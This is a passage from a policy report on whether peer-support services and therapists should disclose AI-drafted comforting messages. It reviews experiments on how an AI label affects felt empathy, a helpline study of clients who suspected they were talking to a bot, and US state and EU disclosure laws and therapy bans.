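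Khadpe's team argue that people treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of its sender's character, whether good or bad. A general dislike of AI would have lowered opinions of the sender in every case. If this holds for peer support, an AI label would mainly make a message weaker evidence that the volunteer is a caring person. However, the studies measured opinions of senders in invented situations, not how comforted anyone felt.

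In some relationships, AI help can look like a sign of care. *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study of people who ask AI for advice on communicating with others, asked how they felt when others did the same. A few thought it was insincere, and one called it "a perfunctory act". Most saw it as evidence of effort. One participant, whom the paper calls Kelly, was moved almost to tears when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her, because her mother was trying so hard to get closer.

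Kelly's reaction suggests that people object less to the AI than to the lack of effort they think it implies. Kelly knew her mother well enough to tell that the message took effort, but a recipient on an anonymous service doesn't know the volunteer. The interviewees all used AI for this purpose themselves, so they had reason to judge it kindly. Khadpe's team proposes testing tools that show the sender's emotional and mental investment. These might reduce the penalty for helpers who made an effort, but would also expose those who didn't.

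### People in acute distress

None of these experiments recruited people because they were in crisis. Most participants were paid volunteers from online research panels or students earning course credit. They either recalled an emotional event, which could be a happy one in Shi's and Wenger's studies, or imagined a sad one. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether their participants needed empathy, and suggest that people in acute need might respond differently.

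The drop in felt empathy when people learn that AI wrote a message could be smaller or larger for people in acute distress than for people recalling a bad week, and it is hard to guess which. Someone frightened at three in the morning may be so relieved by a sensible answer that they don't care who wrote it. For someone who already feels that nobody cares about them, the drop could be far larger. A modest average drop among people recalling a bad week could hide a severe one among a few people in danger, whom a service has the most reason to worry about.

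We also know little from these experiments about later effects, because researchers usually took the ratings within minutes. Shi's study lasted 28 days, but it tracked whom people would prefer to confide in, not whether they recovered from a particular trouble. Whether someone slept that night or asked for help again the following month matters more than a one-point difference on a seven-point scale. A reply labeled as AI-written could feel slightly less warm and still help just as much a week later.

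Working services also differ from experiments because recipients arrive with expectations that the service has set. They may also write repeatedly, and the same label could bother them more or less over time. Koko's ratings came from a real service, but they cannot isolate the effect of its AI note. A service could measure the effect of a label by assigning labels at random among people who had agreed beforehand to receive some unlabeled AI drafts, and by asking them weeks later how they were.

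## Suspicion, discovery and the cost of being found out

Undisclosed AI comforts people more than labelled AI only while they believe that a person wrote the message. They may stop believing this if they grow suspicious, recognise AI's style, or hear the truth from someone who reveals it by accident.

### Clients who doubted human counsellors

The best evidence on suspicion comes from the Vandrevala Foundation's WhatsApp hotline in India. *Are you an AI?*, by Shreya Shah, Akshay Swaminathan and colleagues, analyses 75,777 conversations from 31 May 2024 to 31 March 2025. Human counsellors wrote the replies without AI assistance. The researchers could not rule out that a few secretly used AI against the rules, but they expected this to be rare.

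A language model searched the conversations for clients who suspected they were talking to an AI, and found 1,157, or 1.5%. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. As far as anyone knows, almost all of these clients were talking to a human.

The true level of doubt was probably higher, because the researchers told the model to ignore ambiguous questions such as "Are you real?" and it could not count clients who wondered but said nothing. Some of the clients it did count may have been referring to the automated messages that open many of the helpline's chats. Those messages are clearly marked, but a distressed person can easily miss the mark. More than a third of the suspicious clients (446) raised the subject in the first quarter of the conversation.

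In about half the cases (601), the model found nothing the counsellor did that might have caused the suspicion. In the rest, the most common trigger was an unanswered question (231), followed by repetitive replies (188), impersonal ones (161) and long delays (110). The researchers note that busy counsellors who handle several chats at once, or who follow a standard safety script, may reply this way. A defender of AI drafts could fairly argue that a fast, specific draft might arouse less suspicion than an overworked counsellor's reply.

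Of the 1,157 clients, 250 said they wanted a human and two said they wanted an AI. Most of the others expressed no clear preference. One client wrote, "Seriously please don't lie I don't want ai". People who contact a human helpline and ask who is answering are more likely than most to want a person, so this group doesn't represent the general public, but these are the people a helpline would mislead if it hid its use of AI. Many were in serious trouble, since 322 of the conversations mentioned or implied suicidal thoughts.

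### Answering "Are you a bot?"

Most counsellors (975) reassured the client, often by saying outright that they were human. The other 182 avoided the question and steered the client back to their problem.

| What the client did next | After reassurance | After avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Became less suspicious | 534 | 0 |
| Moved on | 269 | 87 |
| Kept pressing | 129 | 30 |
| Ended the conversation | 33 | 57 |
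| Became hostile | 10 | 8 |

About 18% of clients kept pressing, left or became hostile after reassurance, compared with 52% after avoidance. But this is a correlation, and the two groups of conversations differed from the start. In 133 of the 182 avoidant cases, the model also recorded that the counsellor failed to answer the client's questions. Those conversations may already have been going badly, or the model may have counted the same evasion twice, so avoidance may have caused fewer of these reactions than the table suggests.

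The labels are also rough. The researchers checked the model against trained annotators on a sample of 100 conversations. The model agreed closely with them about how the counsellor had responded (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but only moderately about how the client had reacted (0.53). The annotators agreed with each other no better about client reactions (0.47), and agreement about triggers was weaker still.

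Even so, the results create a problem for anyone who wants to hide AI drafts. The reassurance that seemed to work was usually a plain denial such as "I assure you; this is not ai!" A counsellor who is secretly sending AI drafts cannot write that without lying. "I am a real person" would be true, but the client would take it to mean that a person had composed the messages. The counsellor could avoid the question, but when counsellors in this study did so, about half the clients left, pressed on or became hostile. The remaining option is to tell the truth, with something like "I'm a person, and an AI program helps me word some of my replies." That might reassure many clients, but the study did not test it, because its counsellors were not using AI.

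A rule that only forbids false denials applies more often on a busy text line than one might expect. At the Vandrevala helpline, about 115 clients a month asked whether they were talking to an AI, and the rate more than tripled in ten months. If its counsellors had been using AI secretly, the helpline would have had to lie, evade the question or admit to using AI each time.

### How well people recognise AI-written support

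If people could easily recognise AI's writing, a service could not hide its use of AI for long. Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, tested whether people can recognise it, using 18 invented situations from couple therapy. Thirteen professionals, most of them psychologists, wrote replies, knowing that they were competing with ChatGPT. The researchers then showed 830 Americans one reply to each situation and asked them to guess whether a professional or ChatGPT had written it.

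Participants correctly identified the professionals' replies 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. ChatGPT's replies were nearly twice as long, but participants did not make good use of that clue. Accuracy varied widely by situation, with three-quarters of participants recognizing ChatGPT's reply to one and only a third recognizing its reply to another.

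Clinicians have also failed to tell AI-written answers from human ones. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), 43 licensed Swedish psychologists and psychotherapists judged answers to letters in a newspaper advice column. Experts had written half of the answers and GPT-4 the other half, and the researchers had removed obvious signs of AI such as bullet points. The clinicians identified the source correctly 45% of the time, which is no better than chance. But on a five-point scale of emotional empathy, they gave an average of 4.12 to answers they attributed to an expert and 2.42 to answers they attributed to AI. Suspecting AI may have led them to give lower ratings, or they may have suspected AI because the answers seemed cold.

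Most people will not recognise a single unlabelled AI message, but some readers are much better at it. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that people who often write with language models detect AI-generated articles accurately, while those who rarely use the models do badly and are too sure of themselves. People can also learn this skill. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and told them immediately whether they had picked correctly. Participants improved with this feedback and became more realistic about their own ability. Earlier training had achieved less, raising accuracy only to about 55% according to the summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026).

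A supportive text message is shorter than an article, so it gives a reader fewer clues that AI wrote it. But a client in therapy reads dozens of messages from the same person and can notice when the style changes. As more people write with AI every day, more clients will also know what AI writing sounds like.

### How hidden use comes out

Clients can also discover AI use without inferring it from the writing. In 2025, MIT Technology Review reported on clients who had caught their therapists using ChatGPT. According to Al-Sibai's *Patients Furious at Therapists Secretly Using AI*, therapists had used language models for tasks including answering clients' emails and messages. One client said, "He was taking what I was saying and putting it into ChatGPT." This complaint is as much about confidentiality as about who wrote the replies, and labeling the therapist's messages as AI-assisted would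 not have resolved it.

Reporters look for people who are upset, so these cases do not show how clients usually react. They also do not show how often therapists use AI without being caught, or how many clients found out and did not mind.

Even background use of AI can unsettle a client. Johnston (2026), in an NPR report on therapists who record sessions so that AI can write their notes, interviewed Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas. For two years Quinn had told her therapist things she had told nobody else. Halfway through a session in November 2025, she realised that the therapist was not taking notes as usual. Better AI writing could not have hidden this change in the therapist's habits.

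Suspicion can also become public without proof. The Journal, an Irish news site, reported on a person who had texted a helpline during a panic attack on public transport. A friend, Aoife, read the exchange and told the radio station Newstalk that "it seemed like a very AI-based response". Her impression does not prove that AI wrote it. The organisation said that confidentiality prevented it from discussing individual cases, and that it regularly reviews whether staff follow its protocols. Since a service can hardly publish a conversation to defend itself, it would be better able to answer such complaints if it had already stated publicly whether it uses AI.

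Discovery can change how people see messages they have already received. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), a study of how people describe using AI to write to romantic partners, found that partners who discovered the AI use reinterpreted the whole exchange as inauthentic. One asked, "Couldn't he have put even a LITTLE soul into the apology?" A therapy client might see a year of messages, and the decisions she based on them, in the same way. But the study also found that when people told their partners about the AI themselves, negative reactions far outnumbered positive ones.

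Other research nevertheless suggests that being exposed for using AI is worse than admitting it. *The transparency dilemma*, which reports 13 studies by Schilke and Reimann, found that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI, but that exposure by a third party does more damage. In the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, Schilke called being exposed "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned". *AI-washing* (2025) found a similar order in an experiment with consumers, whose feelings of betrayal averaged 5.51 when a company falsely denied using AI, 5.06 when it admitted using AI, and 4.37 when it truthfully said it used none. Neither paper studied people seeking comfort, who may care more about authorship than customers do.

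### Doubt about messages that people wrote

The supporters interviewed for *PeerPen* predicted authorship spillover, in which doubt spreads to messages that humans wrote alone. Some also expected replies to start sounding alike, and one thought the person who had posted would notice.

The Vandrevala data give some support to the prediction of spillover, because the helpline's clients doubted counsellors who were writing their own messages. But the data do not show that hidden AI on one service causes doubt about another. The clients' suspicion seems to have come from what they already knew about AI in general.

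A mentor who supports teenagers through a text-based app describes the same problem in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Disrupts the Teen Mental Health Field*. New mentees often ask whether the mentor is real, although the app vets its mentors extensively, and some test the mentor. One asked the mentor to "state something that was factually wrong", believing that an AI could not. The app also offers voice messages and video calls, which are more convincing, but some of these teenagers live in unsafe homes where they may not be able to talk aloud.

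Hatch and colleagues' ratings give an idea of what a human helper loses when a reader mistakes their reply for a machine's. Readers scored each reply from 5 to 35 on qualities such as understanding and care.

| Who wrote the reply | Reader believed a therapist wrote it | Reader believed ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 28.80 | 22.74 |
| ChatGPT | 29.97 | 25.50 |

Readers gave the lowest scores to therapists they mistook for ChatGPT. These therapists scored six points below those whom readers correctly identified, and almost three points below ChatGPT when readers recognised it. The gaps probably exaggerate the effect of believing that ChatGPT wrote a reply, because the researchers let readers guess, and readers may have attributed replies they disliked to ChatGPT. But if even part of the six-point gap is real, a volunteer who writes every word can be rated considerably lower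 because other people's use of AI has made readers suspicious.

### When hiding does worse than telling

A simple calculation shows how likely discovery must be before hiding AI involvement comforts people less, on average, than disclosing it. It measures felt empathy in standard deviations, with an ordinary human reply set at zero.

The pooled estimate of AI's advantage over human writers is 0.55, so an unlabelled AI reply is worth 0.55 as long as the recipient believes a person wrote it. One study in the largest set of experiments put the label penalty at 0.34. Open use is therefore worth 0.55 − 0.34 = 0.21. (Yin's experiment, in which the two effects cancelled out, would put it near zero.)

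The cost of discovery is an assumption, because no study has measured it among people seeking emotional support. Call it D, the total amount of felt empathy that a recipient loses on finding out, including the loss that an honest label would have caused. If p is the probability of discovery, then:

- open use is worth 0.55 − 0.34
- hidden use is worth 0.55 − (p × D)

Hiding AI involvement does worse than disclosing it once the probability of discovery, p, exceeds 0.34 ÷ D, where D is the drop caused by discovery, in standard deviations. If D is one standard deviation, the break-even probability is 34%, and a recipient who finds out is left at −0.45, worse off than with an ordinary human reply.

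| Assumed cost of discovery (D) | Break-even probability with a label penalty of 0.34 | With a label penalty of 0.47, as in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 94% |
| 1.0 | 34% | 47% |
| 2.0 | 17% | 24% |

The 0.55 advantage of the AI's writing is the same whether its use is hidden or disclosed, so it is a reason to use AI but does not help decide between the two. That choice depends on how much a label hurts compared with discovery. If discovery hurt no more than a label, hiding AI use would never do worse than disclosing it.

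The consumer experiment offers a rough guide to D. Participants felt more betrayed by a company that hid its use of AI than by one that admitted it, by about a third of a standard deviation. If discovery harmed recipients by that much more than a label would, D would be about 0.68 and the break-even probability 50%. But feeling betrayed by a company is a poor stand-in for how someone would feel on learning that a machine wrote the messages that helped them through a bad night, and D could be much larger.

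The probability of discovery depends on how long the relationship lasts. If each AI-drafted message has a 1% chance of revealing the AI's involvement, the chance that the client has found out reaches about 34% after 42 messages, which is the break-even point when D is 1. A therapist who sends one such message a week would reach it in about ten months. This assumes that discovery spoils the earlier messages too, as it did for the romantic partners. If it spoils only later ones, the therapist can hide the AI for longer before reaching the break-even point.

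For a single anonymous reply, by contrast, if the recipient has a 2% chance of ever finding out, D would have to exceed 17 standard deviations for hiding to do worse than disclosing, which is implausibly large. On a service like Koko, the recipient's own comfort therefore gives little reason to disclose, so the case for disclosure has to rest on the recipient's right to choose and on the effects on everyone else.

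Those wider effects can change the answer, because a service's hidden use of AI tends to be exposed all at once. If exposure also makes people doubt two human-written messages for every AI-drafted one (a ratio that is also assumed), and each doubted message loses 0.34, the total loss with D at 1 is 1.68. The break-even probability then falls from 34% to 20%. Suspicion lowers the value of hidden use further, because some recipients lose part of the comfort without ever finding out for certain.

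Researchers could measure D directly only by deceiving people in distress and then telling them, which an ethics committee should be reluctant to approve. They could more easily interview clients who have already found out, but they would probably miss the clients who matter most to the estimate, those who stopped asking anyone for help.

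## Options for a disclosure rule, from general notice to prohibition

Lawmakers have begun to decide what services must tell people about their use of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states. Most concern software that talks to people directly, but with Koko's 2022 feature, a volunteer sent what the software had written. Applying each kind of rule to that feature shows how well the rule would handle co-written messages.

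### Ordinary consumer law

Without a special rule, a service need not mention AI, but it may not mislead people about what it offers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce this, usually after someone complains. Tennessee has added one sentence to its consumer law that bars anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising that it "is or is able to act as a qualified mental health professional" (LexBlog, 2026). The ban took effect on 1 July 2026, and individuals can sue under it.

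This approach places almost no burden on honest services and lets them choose their own wording. But recipients who never learn that AI wrote a message have no reason to complain, so regulators hear only about deception that someone has discovered.

Koko would have been most open to challenge for promising "real people who truly get you" on a service where GPT-3 wrote some of the replies. A regulator would have had to weigh that promise against the note that Koko says it put on each AI-assisted reply. Because Koko is a nonprofit, a state would probably have handled the case. Tennessee's law would not have applied, because Koko never presented GPT-3 as a professional.

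### A notice before the first message

The Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2025), part of the bill HB 452, require suppliers of mental health chatbots to clearly disclose that the chatbot is AI "and not a human" before anyone can use it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required a similar notice from providers of AI systems that interact directly with people, unless it is obvious that the system is AI.

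Other states regulate companion chatbots, AI products that keep up a relationship with the user. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 laws require a notice that the user is talking to AI. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in effect, and the other nine start in 2027. California's law, SB 243, requires the notice only if a "reasonable person" would otherwise think they were chatting with a human. Advocates told Axios that this vague test invites disputes.

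An early notice is easy to provide and reaches recipients before they have told their story. A one-sentence notice is accurate for every message from a declared chatbot, but on a service where AI helps people write some replies, it does not show which ones.

Utah's wording, that recipients are dealing with AI "and not a human," would have been false for Koko because a volunteer read and sent every reply. It might also have led people to write things they did not want a stranger to read. A law for co-written messages would need to require a service to disclose both the AI and the person. The explanation Morris says Koko gave at sign-up might have met such a requirement, but its wording is unknown.

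### A label on each message

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, comes closest to requiring message labels. It covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the top of an email and stay on screen throughout a live chat.

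A clinic can leave out the disclaimer if a licensed or certified health provider has read and reviewed the message. The legislature in effect accepted that a helper who checks a draft becomes its author. This is sensible for a message about a blood test, because the doctor's check guards against the main danger, a medical mistake. But checking a message of sympathy does not show that the sender felt any sympathy or gave the recipient much thought. A regulator would also find it hard to tell a careful review from a quick glance.

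Cavalier and colleagues tested a label on AI-drafted replies to patients in a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*. They asked about 1,450 members of a Duke University patient panel to read replies to invented messages about a prescription refill, a drug's side effects and a possible cancer on a scan. Some readers learned that the doctor had used automated tools, others saw only the doctor's name, and others saw no author. Readers were more satisfied with the AI's text than with clinicians' text, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Learning about the tools lowered their satisfaction by only about 0.1 points.

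This label did little damage, perhaps because it named the doctor first. But "automated tools" is vague, and some readers may have pictured a template or a spell checker, so the label may have reduced comfort only slightly because it told them little. The patients were also judging medical information in invented cases, so the study can't show how a grieving person would react to the same line under a message of condolence.

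Koko says it labelled its AI-assisted replies although no law required it to, but its label, "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", is as unclear as "automated tools". AB 3030 would not have applied, because Koko was not a clinic and its volunteers were not writing about clinical information. If it had applied, Koko could not have used the exemption for reviewed messages, because its volunteers were not licensed. It would have had to use plainer words and tell recipients how to reach a human.

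### A truthful answer on request

Utah's mental health chatbots must also disclose that they are AI whenever a user asks. Mondaq's *New Utah AI laws change disclosure requirements and identity protections* describes a similar duty in the state's general AI law, which applies when a consumer asks a business whether they are dealing with AI. Tobey and colleagues report that Washington's companion chatbot law, which starts in 2027, requires providers to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to any user that they are human, while several other states ban the claim only when the user is a minor.

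This rule helps people who care enough to ask and places only a small burden on everyone else, but few people ask. If the Indian helpline had been using AI drafts, a duty to answer truthfully would have left about 98.5% of its conversations unchanged.

A rule requiring truthful answers when recipients ask about AI involvement would have done almost nothing at Koko. Recipients could not write back to the helper, so they could ask only Koko Bot. The bot could have answered truthfully only if Koko had linked it to a record of how the helper had written the reply.

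### Written consent

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines consent as a written agreement that is informed, specific and freely given, and that the person can withdraw. Accepting general terms of use that mention AI "along with other unrelated information" does not count, and neither does closing a pop-up. Koko's standard user agreement, on which Morris partly relied, would not meet this definition.

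Illinois requires this consent only when a therapist records or transcribes a session and wants to use AI for tasks such as preparing notes. The therapist must first tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what purpose.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* (2026) requires therapists to get similar consent before using AI to record or transcribe sessions. They may not deny therapy to a client who refuses or later withdraws consent. One agreement covers later sessions unless the purpose or manner of use materially changes. These details make Colorado's version the better model for co-written messages, because a client who has to choose between AI and no therapy isn't really free to refuse.

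Written consent protects the recipient's choice and privacy better than a notice, which people can ignore. It also takes longer. A therapist can go through a form at the first appointment, but some people who contact a crisis line would leave before finishing one. At Koko, a specific question before the first post ("May we show you replies that AI helped to write?") would have given adults a real choice if Koko could find volunteers to write the other replies. Because many of its users were minors, Koko would also have had to decide when a parent's agreement was necessary, which is hard to ask for on an anonymous service.

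### Repeated reminders

States require reminders at different intervals. Utah requires a new notice when a user returns after more than seven days away. New York's companion law requires one at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Every three hours, operators of companion chatbots in California must remind users known to be minors that they are talking to AI, and suggest a break.

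Under Utah's interval, someone who opens the chatbot every two weeks sees the notice each time, but someone who opens it every day may never see it again after the first time unless they ask. The daily user is more likely to have become attached to the chatbot, and New York's rule shows them the notice every day.

Whether reminders help is uncertain. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health communication, have argued that reminders that a chatbot is not human could harm isolated users. They say that people who seek out a chatbot for company generally know what it is, and that someone with nobody else to talk to may feel lonelier each time the software repeats it. Their argument draws on earlier research on chatbot users, not on a trial of reminders, but it gives legislators a reason to test a reminder interval before setting one in law.

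The risk seems smaller for co-written messages, because a reminder about them can let a lonely person know that somebody is there. An example is "AI helps our volunteers write some replies, and a volunteer reads everything you send." This reminder would also correct the false impression of anyone who had forgotten the notice at sign-up.

A rule like Utah's would have improved on Koko's sign-up explanation. Many users had joined before GPT-3 was added in October 2022, and they would have seen a notice about the change when they returned after a week away. Reminders every three hours would have been irrelevant to a service that delivers one short reply at a time.

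### Bans on AI therapy

Some states have banned AI therapy, even when the provider discloses it. Published counts differ. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, names Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, counts six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight such laws, including Utah's and Delaware's but not Colorado's.

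Most of the disagreement is about what counts as a ban. Utah permits mental health chatbots and regulates them. Tennessee forbids only a particular claim. Colorado forbids similar claims and limits how therapists may use AI, but its act does not generally forbid companies to offer AI support. The other five states on Ruder's list forbid companies to offer therapy provided only by a machine.

| State | In force since | What the law forbids |
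|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 1 July 2025 | AI programmed to provide mental health care, or presented as a therapist or doctor |
| Illinois | 1 August 2025 | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts |
| Vermont | 17 June 2026 | Mental health services that no mental health professional provides, outside approved research |
| Rhode Island | 22 June 2026 | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts |
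| Maine | 29 July 2026 | Therapy that no licensed professional provides, outside approved research |
| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Colorado | 12 August 2026 | Presenting AI's output as a licensed therapist's, or claiming that AI provides psychotherapy |

Sources disagree on two of these dates. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 for Rhode Island, but the bill's text says it takes effect "upon passage". Becker's may have confused it with the state's separate companion-chatbot law, which does start in 2027. For Maine's law, the law firm Orrick gives 14 July, while Becker's gives 29 July, the date the Maine Hospital Association (2026) gives for all the session's non-emergency laws.

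California's SB 903 would have forbidden AI to provide or advertise therapy and set standards for how professionals use it. The legislature passed the bill by 40–0 and 74–1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

### Whether a therapist may send an AI draft

The bans were written mainly with chatbots in mind, and they differ widely in how they treat a therapist's AI draft. The Illinois act lets licensed professionals use AI only for administrative and "supplementary" work that involves no therapeutic communication, which it defines to include "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy". A therapist who has AI draft her reply to a grieving client therefore seems to break the law, even if she rewrites half of it and the client has agreed. She might argue that the draft is one of the "therapeutic recommendations" that the act allows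 AI to generate if she reviews and approves them. No court is known to have ruled on that reading.

Nevada's law is similarly strict. According to a summary on the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board's website, it lets human providers use AI only for administrative functions, with independent review of the output.

Vermont takes nearly the opposite position. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets a mental health professional use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law if the professional "reviews and approves" the services. The act does not require the professional to tell the client. A state advisory council must report by 15 January 2027 on how to regulate professionals' use of AI, so these rules may change.

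The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) appears to let AI communicate with a client if the client has an established relationship with the therapist and has consented. Moen describes the law as copying Illinois's structure almost word for word, but this clause is a large difference between the two laws.

Colorado's act allows AI to take part in therapeutic communication only while therapist and client are both present in real time, so reviewing the exchange afterwards is not enough. A therapist who answers emails with AI drafts may therefore be breaking the rule, though she can argue that the AI never interacts with the client. She may have more trouble with another clause, which forbids using any phrase in an AI system's output that implies a licensed therapist is providing it. An AI draft with a therapist's signature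 under it arguably implies this.

### What a ban takes away

Critics of bans reply that bans take help away from people who have no alternative, such as someone on a six-month waiting list for a human therapist. Even supporters of SB 903 have described the shortage of care. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, reports that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers and that a growing number of people have turned to chatbots.

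A ban may not move people in distress away from AI. The Illinois act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and it is hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that makes no such claim. If companies withdraw products designed for mental health, some users will turn to a general chatbot instead, which may be less suitable.

Supporters can answer that states have never accepted a shortage as a reason to let an unlicensed person practise as a therapist. A licence gives the client a board to complain to, and an AI product on its own offers nothing comparable. Some bans also allow research on whether AI therapy works. Vermont lets a company offer it as part of an approved study, and Maine has a research exception. Under US research rules, a private service can avoid review by not doing research. Vermont's law creates the opposite incentive, because an approved study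 is one of the few lawful ways for a company to offer AI care there.

The critics' reply is much weaker against a ban on AI drafts, because a therapist who has to write her own messages is still available, although she may respond less often. It is unclear how much less often, since the Indian hotline survey and the Dutch helpline trial had conflicting results on speed.

### Why a notice may not be enough

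Many supporters of bans think disclosure is the wrong remedy. A person in crisis may be unable to weigh what a notice means, and the notice does not improve the help they receive. A service might also treat the notice as proof that it has done its duty, a concern Hatherley raised about disclosing the use of medical AI.

Knowing that a chatbot is an AI may not make people careful about what they tell it. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had found an AI chatbot empathic. Most did not believe that the AI shared their feelings or cared about them as a person would, but they still told it more sensitive things than they otherwise would have, because it understood their situation in detail and gave useful help.

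These people already knew they were talking to an AI, and knowing it did not hold them back. The researchers recruited only people who had felt empathy from a chatbot, so the interviews cannot show how common this is, but they undermine the assumption that people overshare because they mistake software for a person. A notice aimed at privacy would have to explain who can read what the user types and how long the company keeps it.

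Legislators seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. All 12 companion laws that Tobey and colleagues examined combine the AI notice with a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Oregon's also requires providers to use clinical best practices to decide what happens when a user keeps expressing such thoughts after a referral. In October 2026, New York, whose companion law already had both parts, enacted wider limits on how chatbots may behave with children, according to the Associated Press article *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

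Disclosure is still useful because it supports the recipient's right to choose, but safety needs its own rules, such as keeping AI drafts away from suicidal recipients or having trained staff check them. This is a reason to object to services whose only safeguard is a notice, and to any law that accepts a notice as a defence.

### The volunteer who sends an AI draft

Hardly any of these laws clearly apply when a volunteer on a peer-support app asks a chatbot for a kind reply and sends it as their own.

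Laws on chatbots regulate software that converses with the user. Utah's covers only AI that generates its output "with limited or no human oversight", according to the copy of the chapter in utahlexgraph's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health*. A volunteer provides some oversight by reading the draft before sending it, but very little if they don't read it. Article 50 has a similar gap because its duty to inform covers people who interact directly with the AI, and here that is the volunteer, who already knows. The article also requires disclosure of AI-written text, but only if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

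The therapy laws mostly leave volunteers out on purpose. Illinois and Rhode Island exempt peer support, which Illinois defines as encouragement and guidance, without clinical intervention, from people with "lived experience" of mental health conditions or recovery from substance use. Many Koko helpers would qualify, since they had come to the service for help themselves. A crisis line volunteer with no such history fits the definition less clearly. But if Illinois treated that volunteer's work as therapy, it would be unlawful without a licence even if no AI was involved, which the legislature is unlikely to have intended.

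Vermont counts licensed and certified peer support providers as mental health professionals, so they may use AI as other professionals may, with review and without telling anyone. Ordinary volunteers have no certificate and fall outside that definition. Colorado's impersonation clause protects the titles of licensed therapists, which volunteers do not claim.

The result is hard to defend. Illinois apparently bars a trained counsellor from using AI to draft a comforting reply, even if she explains the tool and her client consents in writing, yet an untrained volunteer may send a stranger an AI draft without disclosing it. Legislators had good reason to spare volunteers the penalties designed for professionals, which reach $10,000 per violation in Illinois. They could have placed a duty on the volunteers' organisation instead, because it usually chooses the tool and writes the promises that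 recipients rely on.

The remaining option is consumer law, which can reach an organisation that advertises human support and supplies something else. It works less well when volunteers use AI without permission, because the organisation may not know. Maine's general chatbot statute also fits this case poorly. Recording Law's *Maine AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026) describes it as forbidding businesses to use a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think they are "engaging with a human being", unless there is clear notice. Someone who receives a volunteer's message is engaging with a human being and is mistaken only about who wrote the words.

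### What AI developers require

The companies whose models write the drafts also set conditions in their customer terms. The Anthropic usage policy that took effect in September 2025 treated therapy and mental health as a high-risk use. A qualified professional had to review such output before it reached anyone, and customers who presented it directly to consumers had to disclose the AI's part, at least at the start of each session. General wellness advice, such as tips on stress or sleep, was exempt. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbade tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

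On paper, Anthropic's version covers some cases that the statutes miss. An operator that let unqualified volunteers send AI replies to people with serious mental health problems could have breached it, even if every message was labelled. A reply comforting someone after a bad exam might have counted as wellness advice and been exempt. OpenAI's rule is less relevant to peer support, because offering sympathy doesn't require a licence.

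These are contracts between companies. A recipient cannot enforce them and usually will not know which model wrote the message. The developer can see the text that passes through its system but not whether a volunteer later signed it. It can cut off a service it catches breaking the terms, but it has little chance of catching one volunteer with a personal account.

### The options compared

Several of these rules work better together, and Utah already combines an early notice, a repeated notice and an answer on request. The table lists each rule separately to show what it would add.

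| Rule | Example in force, December 2026 | What it protects | Main cost or gap | Effect on Koko's 2022 feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer law only | Tennessee's ban on advertising AI as a professional | People misled by a false promise | Someone must discover the deception first | Would have put the promise of "real people" in question |
| General notice | Utah, before first use; EU, Article 50 | The choice to confide or leave | People forget it, and it does not identify AI-assisted replies | Might have been met at sign-up, depending on the wording |
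| Message label | California AB 3030, unless a licensed provider reviews the message | Accurate beliefs about each message | Some loss of comfort; soft wording may not inform | Koko says it had one, but the wording was unclear |
| Truthful answer on request | Utah, whenever a user asks | People who already suspect | Most people never ask | Almost none, as recipients could not write back |
| Notice and written consent | Colorado, for AI recording of therapy sessions | Choice and privacy | Some people in crisis will leave; someone must write the other replies | Would have required a specific question and a human-only option |
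| Repeated reminders | New York, daily and every three hours | People who forget, or who joined before AI arrived | May hurt isolated users; little evidence on timing | Would have told returning users about GPT-3 |
| Ban on AI therapy | Illinois, Nevada, Maine, Rhode Island, Vermont | Clients, from care with no accountable professional | Removes an option where therapists are scarce | Probably none where the law exempts peer support |
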